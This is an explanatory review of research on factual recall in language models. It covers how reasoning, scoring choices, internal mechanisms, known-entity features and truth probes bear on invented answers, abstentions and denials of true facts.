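Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps with simple facts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off, taking up to 100 answers to each question. Thinking increased the chance that at least one answer was right for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. (A right answer somewhere among 100 is weak evidence of storage if the question asks for a year, since a spread of guesses could include it.)

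The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Even this meaningless text raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions made from Wikidata facts. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition worsened the results on SimpleQA Verified.

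The content of the thinking matters too. Without thinking, Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off and gave Flash the facts from that list, except that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Related facts seem to make a stored fact easier to recall.

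The model produces these related facts itself, so it may invent some of them. On SimpleQA Verified, Flash's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checkable fact in its thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference is probably because hard questions lead to more errors in both the thinking and the answer. But when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, those containing a false fact still tended to do worse. So although thinking can prevent inventions, it can also contribute to them. It can contribute to denials too, as when GPT-4o stopped confirming the novelist's university once it reasoned before answering.

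Further training may improve recall without adding facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, can improve it. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model reliably give right answers that it had previously given only rarely. This works only if the model occasionally finds the right answer, so it would help little with the facts in *Inside-Out* that never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

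### Why WikiProfile gives no rate of denial or invention

WikiProfile's grades exclude replies that attempt no answer. A model that said "I don't know" seven times out of eight would get a grade of 1 if its one answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that fails a question has therefore given at least one wrong answer, but the grade doesn't show whether it usually answered wrongly or usually abstained.

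Under 5% of replies were ungraded, including answers that were only partly right. But the prompt included the instruction "respond only with the answer to the question", which discourages abstention. A recall failure that led to an invented answer here might lead to "I don't know" if the prompt allowed it. The results don't show whether invention or abstention would be more common in ordinary use.

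Like BEAR's rankings, the multiple-choice questions show only which answer a model prefers, not whether it would accept or reject each one separately, so they don't give a denial rate.

The researchers could run the missing test by turning each option into a separate yes-or-no question. This would give one true statement and three false ones, so they could compare denials and false acceptances across the five profiles. The test would also help explain why models lean further towards "no" on questions they can't answer. Song and colleagues identified those questions by what the models could produce, so the models may have stored some of those facts but been unable to recall them.

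### Right answers marked wrong

Some apparent losses of knowledge come from the scoring. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B further on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia questions from TriviaQA. They scored replies by exact match, which accepts a reply only if it matches a listed answer after minor tidying. The score fell from 65% to 44%, as if the training had erased about a third of the trivia the model could recall.

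They also made multiple-choice versions of a subset of the questions. Exact match on this subset fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training but got wrong by exact match after it. In 77.3% of these cases, the reply was in the wrong format or too long. For example, one reply started correctly but continued into an explanation. The medical examples had paired each right option with an explanation, so the model had probably learned from them to add one.

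The remaining 68 cases included wrong names, refusals and right answers in a form that exact match rejected, so fewer than a quarter of the 300 were clear inventions. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers, which shows that the training had not erased most of these facts.

Exact-match scoring counts a right answer followed by an unwanted explanation as an error, even though it is neither a denial of a true fact nor an invented falsehood. This mistake is less likely when a language model grades the answers. WikiProfile's grader, for instance, accepts a right answer anywhere in a reply as long as nothing else in the reply contradicts it.

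## What happens inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can follow the calculation behind an answer layer by layer, change one part of it and see whether the answer changes. They now have a fairly detailed account of how some models recall facts and how they invent false ones. They understand much less about what happens when a model denies a true statement.

### From the name to the answer

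A model given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" should complete it with "Apple". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which every layer updates in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds information to each token's list separately, based on what that list already contains. The model predicts the next word from the last token's list, so anything it has stored about Beats Music has to move from the name's tokens to the list for "by".

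In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this route in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two very old open models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They first stopped the last token from drawing on the subject's name across a band of neighbouring layers, such as nine of GPT-2's 48. When the band was in the middle or upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

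To see what the name's list of numbers contained, Geva and colleagues converted it into words, using the same step that turns a model's final layer into output. For Iron Man, GPT-2's high-scoring words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". For Joe Montana, GPT-J's included "NFL" and "quarterback". By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The researchers then switched off either the MLPs or the attention in ten consecutive layers of GPT-2. Without the early MLPs, the share of related words fell by about 88%, but without attention it fell by less than 30%. So the early MLPs gather most of the attributes at the name.

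Most of those attributes are irrelevant to any particular question. Where attention extracted the right answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's list. Yet for 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the top word in what attention added to the last token matched the model's eventual answer in at least one layer. For the MLPs, this happened on 31% of prompts.

Attention heads can store facts as well as retrieve them from MLPs. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights contained the link between subject and answer. The conversion into words is only approximate, especially in the early layers.

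*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but found that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) reviews recent studies in which several mechanisms, working at the subject, the relation and the last token, add up to the answer. Findings about recall in GPT-J may therefore not hold for current models, particularly those hundreds of times larger.

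### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A further problem with studying only correct completions is that a model can be right without recalling anything. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 1,209 prompts behind the best-known GPT-2 results. They judged that 510 probably encouraged such shortcuts and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

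They therefore built new test sets, called PrISM, that separate four cases, and repeated the blocking experiment on each case. The last two columns give the largest drop in the probability of GPT-2's prediction, or the range where the researchers reported one.

| Case | How they selected it | Name blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct, stable across rewordings, well-known fact, no shortcut detected | 80% | 15–45% |
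| Shortcut | Stable across rewordings, but about an invented subject | None | 20% |
| Guess | Right type of answer, not stable across rewordings | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | The next word doesn't complete a fact | 7% | 50% |

Exact recall depends even more on the name, and less on the other words, than Geva and colleagues found. Their figures seem to average over recall and guessing. The model still makes shortcut predictions without access to the name, which is surprising because some of them are guesses from a name. But the group also includes guesses from the wording, such as "London" after "was born in", which don't need a name. Saynova and colleagues suggest that these predictions come mainly from the MLPs at the last token.

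They also ran an older experiment called causal tracing, in which the researcher scrambles the name and then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones bring the prediction back. For exact recall, the states that mattered most were in the middle-layer MLPs at the end of the name, as earlier studies had reported. Shortcuts and guesses didn't show this pattern when tested separately, but an equal mixture of recall, shortcuts and guesses did. An average over mixed prompts can therefore suggest recall even when most of the prompts don't involve it.

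A small classifier given only the causal-tracing results could identify the case 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. That might eventually help testers throw out lucky answers. However, the labels are imperfect because the filters missed some shortcuts. The results also changed with how probable the prediction was, so part of the difference between recall and guessing may be a difference in confidence.

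Shortcuts matter for counting errors because they tend to produce the same answer when a question is reworded, so a tester who uses rewording to weed out guesses will not remove them. Saynova and colleagues tested only completions, but the same shortcut would presumably affect verdicts too. A model that infers citizenship from a Korean-sounding name will accept that the person is South Korean and deny that they are Swedish, whichever is true. The denial would come from a general rule about names, and the model might hold no information about that person.

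### Where the path breaks

If recall means gathering attributes and then selecting one, it can fail at either step. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors of three models by which step failed. They gave each model about 80,000 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital city of France is", and took its most probable capitalised token as the answer. They excluded prompts for which the model's top 50 tokens included no capitalised one. The test doesn't allow a model to abstain, so every error is an invented falsehood.

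For each error, researchers converted the MLP outputs at the end of the subject's name into words and looked for the right answer. If it did not rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they attributed the error to the step that gathers the subject's attributes. If it did, the model had apparently gathered the right attribute and then selected another.

| Model | Right answers | Errors from gathering too little | Errors from selecting the wrong attribute |
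|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

An error of selection resembles what Calderon and colleagues call a recall failure. However, the shares in the table depend heavily on the 1% cutoff, which for Llama 2 includes 320 tokens. A common answer like "France" might be among them for almost any European subject, whether or not the model has stored the particular fact. Counting how often a wrong country passes the same test would be a useful control.

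The intervention gives independent support for the two kinds of failure. Yu and colleagues first ran each failed prompt normally. Then they added random noise to the subject's name and kept the runs in which the noise happened to move the model towards the right answer. Finally, they swapped single internal states between the two runs and measured the effect on this quantity:

degree of error = log(probability of the wrong answer ÷ probability of the right answer)

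For errors of gathering, the states with the most influence came from the lower-layer MLPs at the subject's name. For errors of selection, they came from upper-layer attention just before the answer. (The paper describes the noisy runs as ones in which the model preferred the right answer, but its stated cut-off is a log ratio below 1. With natural logarithms, that would also admit runs in which the wrong answer was still up to 2.7 times as probable.)

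The two kinds of error also differ in ways that don't rely on the 1% line. Errors of selection were more fragile: 55% of the random noise pushed the model towards the right answer, compared with 14% for errors of gathering. In both cases, the subject's name was linked more strongly to the wrong answer than to the right one, but all the links were weaker for errors of gathering. Yu and colleagues write that models were less certain when making errors of gathering, but the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) they report is slightly lower for those errors, at 4.54, than for errors of selection, at 4.76.

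They then tried to repair both steps by training each model further on questions it had got wrong, with an added target that raised the right answer in the MLP outputs and lowered the wrong one in the attention outputs. On reworded versions of real Google queries, Llama 2 then got 47.6% right, compared with 41.8% after ordinary further training. It also kept 95.5% of the answers it had previously got right, compared with 82.3%. The training supplied the right answers, so this doesn't prove that the model already had them, but it does suggest that the two steps are sensible places to intervene.

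### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signals that lead a model to decline some questions. They studied two sizes of Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, respond to something a person can recognise.

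Researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They searched for features that were active for one group and not the other. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The first also responds to *12 Angry Men* and the second to *20 Angry Men*, so neither is specific to athletes. The features that best separated known from unknown names across all four types were in the middle layers.

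To find out whether the features do anything, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the activations at the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn:

new activation = old activation + α × feature direction

The number α sets how strongly a feature is added, and the experiments used a value large enough that the added part was about twice the size of the original activation. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature made the small Gemma chat model decline to answer nearly every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case the unmodified model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, and the model with the feature added made up an answer. Random features served as a comparison. The effects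 were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

The features also affect recall. The attention heads that carry attributes to the answer give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to a name the model knew, those heads gave it less weight. The feature can therefore make the model both more likely to refuse and less able to recall the fact.

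*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. According to a blog review of the paper, the model treats a name as unfamiliar by default and declines to answer, and features for known names switch the refusal off. The review's example of how this can fail is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the fact in question. The model then invents an answer.

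This explanation fits people and films better than it fits facts. A model can recognise Michael Jordan without having stored his shoe size. So Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal tied to the particular question. In an earlier small Gemma chat model, they found a feature whose activity differed between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases such as a fire's cause remaining "under investigation". It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing, so it is useful but would miss many invented answers.

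### Declining is not denying

The features for known and unknown names clearly influence abstentions and inventions, but it doesn't follow that they influence denials.

Ferrando and colleagues ran one yes-or-no test, asking the small Gemma model whether it was sure that it knew a given player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the known-name feature pushed it further towards "yes", and adding the unknown-name feature to known names pushed it towards "no", though the effects were modest. The test provides no denial rate, because it included no true statements about the named people or things, and a "no" to its question is an admission of ignorance.

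A link between the unknown-name feature and denials is still plausible. Song and colleagues found that most of the models they tested leaned furthest towards "no" on questions the models couldn't answer, and a model might be unable to answer because a name is unfamiliar. The feature might strengthen the attention heads that favour "No", or it might just weaken recall and leave the model to guess.

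An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by adding the unknown-name feature while asking the model about a fact it reliably gets right, in both the original and the reversed wording. If the model started answering "no" to both, the feature would be biasing it towards denial. If it answered randomly, the feature would only be interfering with recall. If it answered "I don't know", the feature's effect would be limited to abstention.

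### Truth probes and their cut-offs

Truth probes come closer to true-or-false questions. To make one, a researcher runs true and false statements through a model, records the activations at one layer and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. A simple choice is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The probe then scores a new statement by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results:

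score = direction · activation

A higher score means the statement looks more like the true ones. The cut-off determines how the errors divide, as it does for a model's own yes-or-no answers, but here the researcher chooses it. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for true statements and on −1 for false ones.

| Cut-off | True statements the probe calls false | False statements the probe calls true |
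|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 50% |
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |

The model and the direction are the same in every row, and d′ is 2 throughout. Only the cut-off changes, so the last row is not evidence that the model internally rejects half of all true facts.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online research report, tests about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model. The probes combine eight methods of finding a direction with 18 datasets and ten layers. For most datasets, the report checks whether a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question, which requires no cut-off. Two datasets have no such pairs, so the report uses whichever cut-off worked best. Both procedures are fair tests of whether a direction carries information about truth, but neither shows whether the model leans towards denial.

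The directions do seem to carry such information. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the dataset being tested, even when they were trained on a different one. The best probe averaged about 93% accuracy.

A probe might instead be detecting how likely a sentence is to appear in text, since true statements are often more likely to appear than false ones. Negated statements help separate the two, because "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false but resembles a common true sentence. In a comment on the report, a researcher from one of the studies it replicates describes a test of this on Llama 2 70B. For negated statements about cities, truth correlated at −0.63 with the probability the model assigned to the sentence, yet truth probes often still worked.

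Researchers need to compare even a good probe's errors with the model's answers before treating them as the model's errors. Suppose a model answers "no" to a true statement that the probe scores as true. The activations then contain something that marks the statement as true, and the model may have failed to use it. That would be a kind of denial, similar to Gemma's failure to name the maker of the Volvo B58. But a probe trained on human labels may have learned what people would call correct rather than anything the model relies on. To show that the model uses the probe's direction, a researcher would have to change the activations along it and see whether the answers change, as Ferrando and colleagues did with names.

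If both the model and the probe reject the true statement, there are at least three explanations. The fact may be missing from the model, the probe may have failed to find it, or the cut-off may be too high.

### Reading relations

The same caution applies to probes for the relation a model is using. Popovič and Färber tested four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, the model is completing a sentence about the actor Jackie Shroff and is about to name his child, Tiger Shroff. The probe must identify the relation as "child" from the activations just before the name.

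With 16 relations to choose from and five training examples of each, the average F1 ranged from 67% to 72% across the four models. F1 varied widely between relations. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to and only 40% for the relation "part of".

The probe's precision was lower for relations with many possible objects, and for relations whose subjects and objects tend to be connected in several other ways. Popovič and Färber suggest that signals for several relations may overlap in the activations, which would make a linear probe less accurate even when the model writes the right object. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks information about what things are part of. Popovič and Färber also traced each prediction back to the attention heads and words that contributed most, and they stress that this explains the probe's predictions, not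 the model's.

They cite a more direct use of linear methods by Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that a linear transformation approximates the model's retrieval step well for some relations. Researchers can therefore decode relational information from activations partway through the model. This could recover the right attribute even when the model is about to write a wrong one. Yu and colleagues got a cruder version of this result by converting activations into words. In 78% of Llama 2's errors, the right answer was among the top 1% of tokens.

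Even an accurate relation probe can't show whether a model tends towards denial or false acceptance. The probe must assign each pair one of 16 relations, so every mistake is a false negative for the correct relation and a false positive for the assigned one, and the two totals are always equal. The test also contains no pairs that lack all 16 relations, so it never tests whether the probe can reject a relation that doesn't hold.
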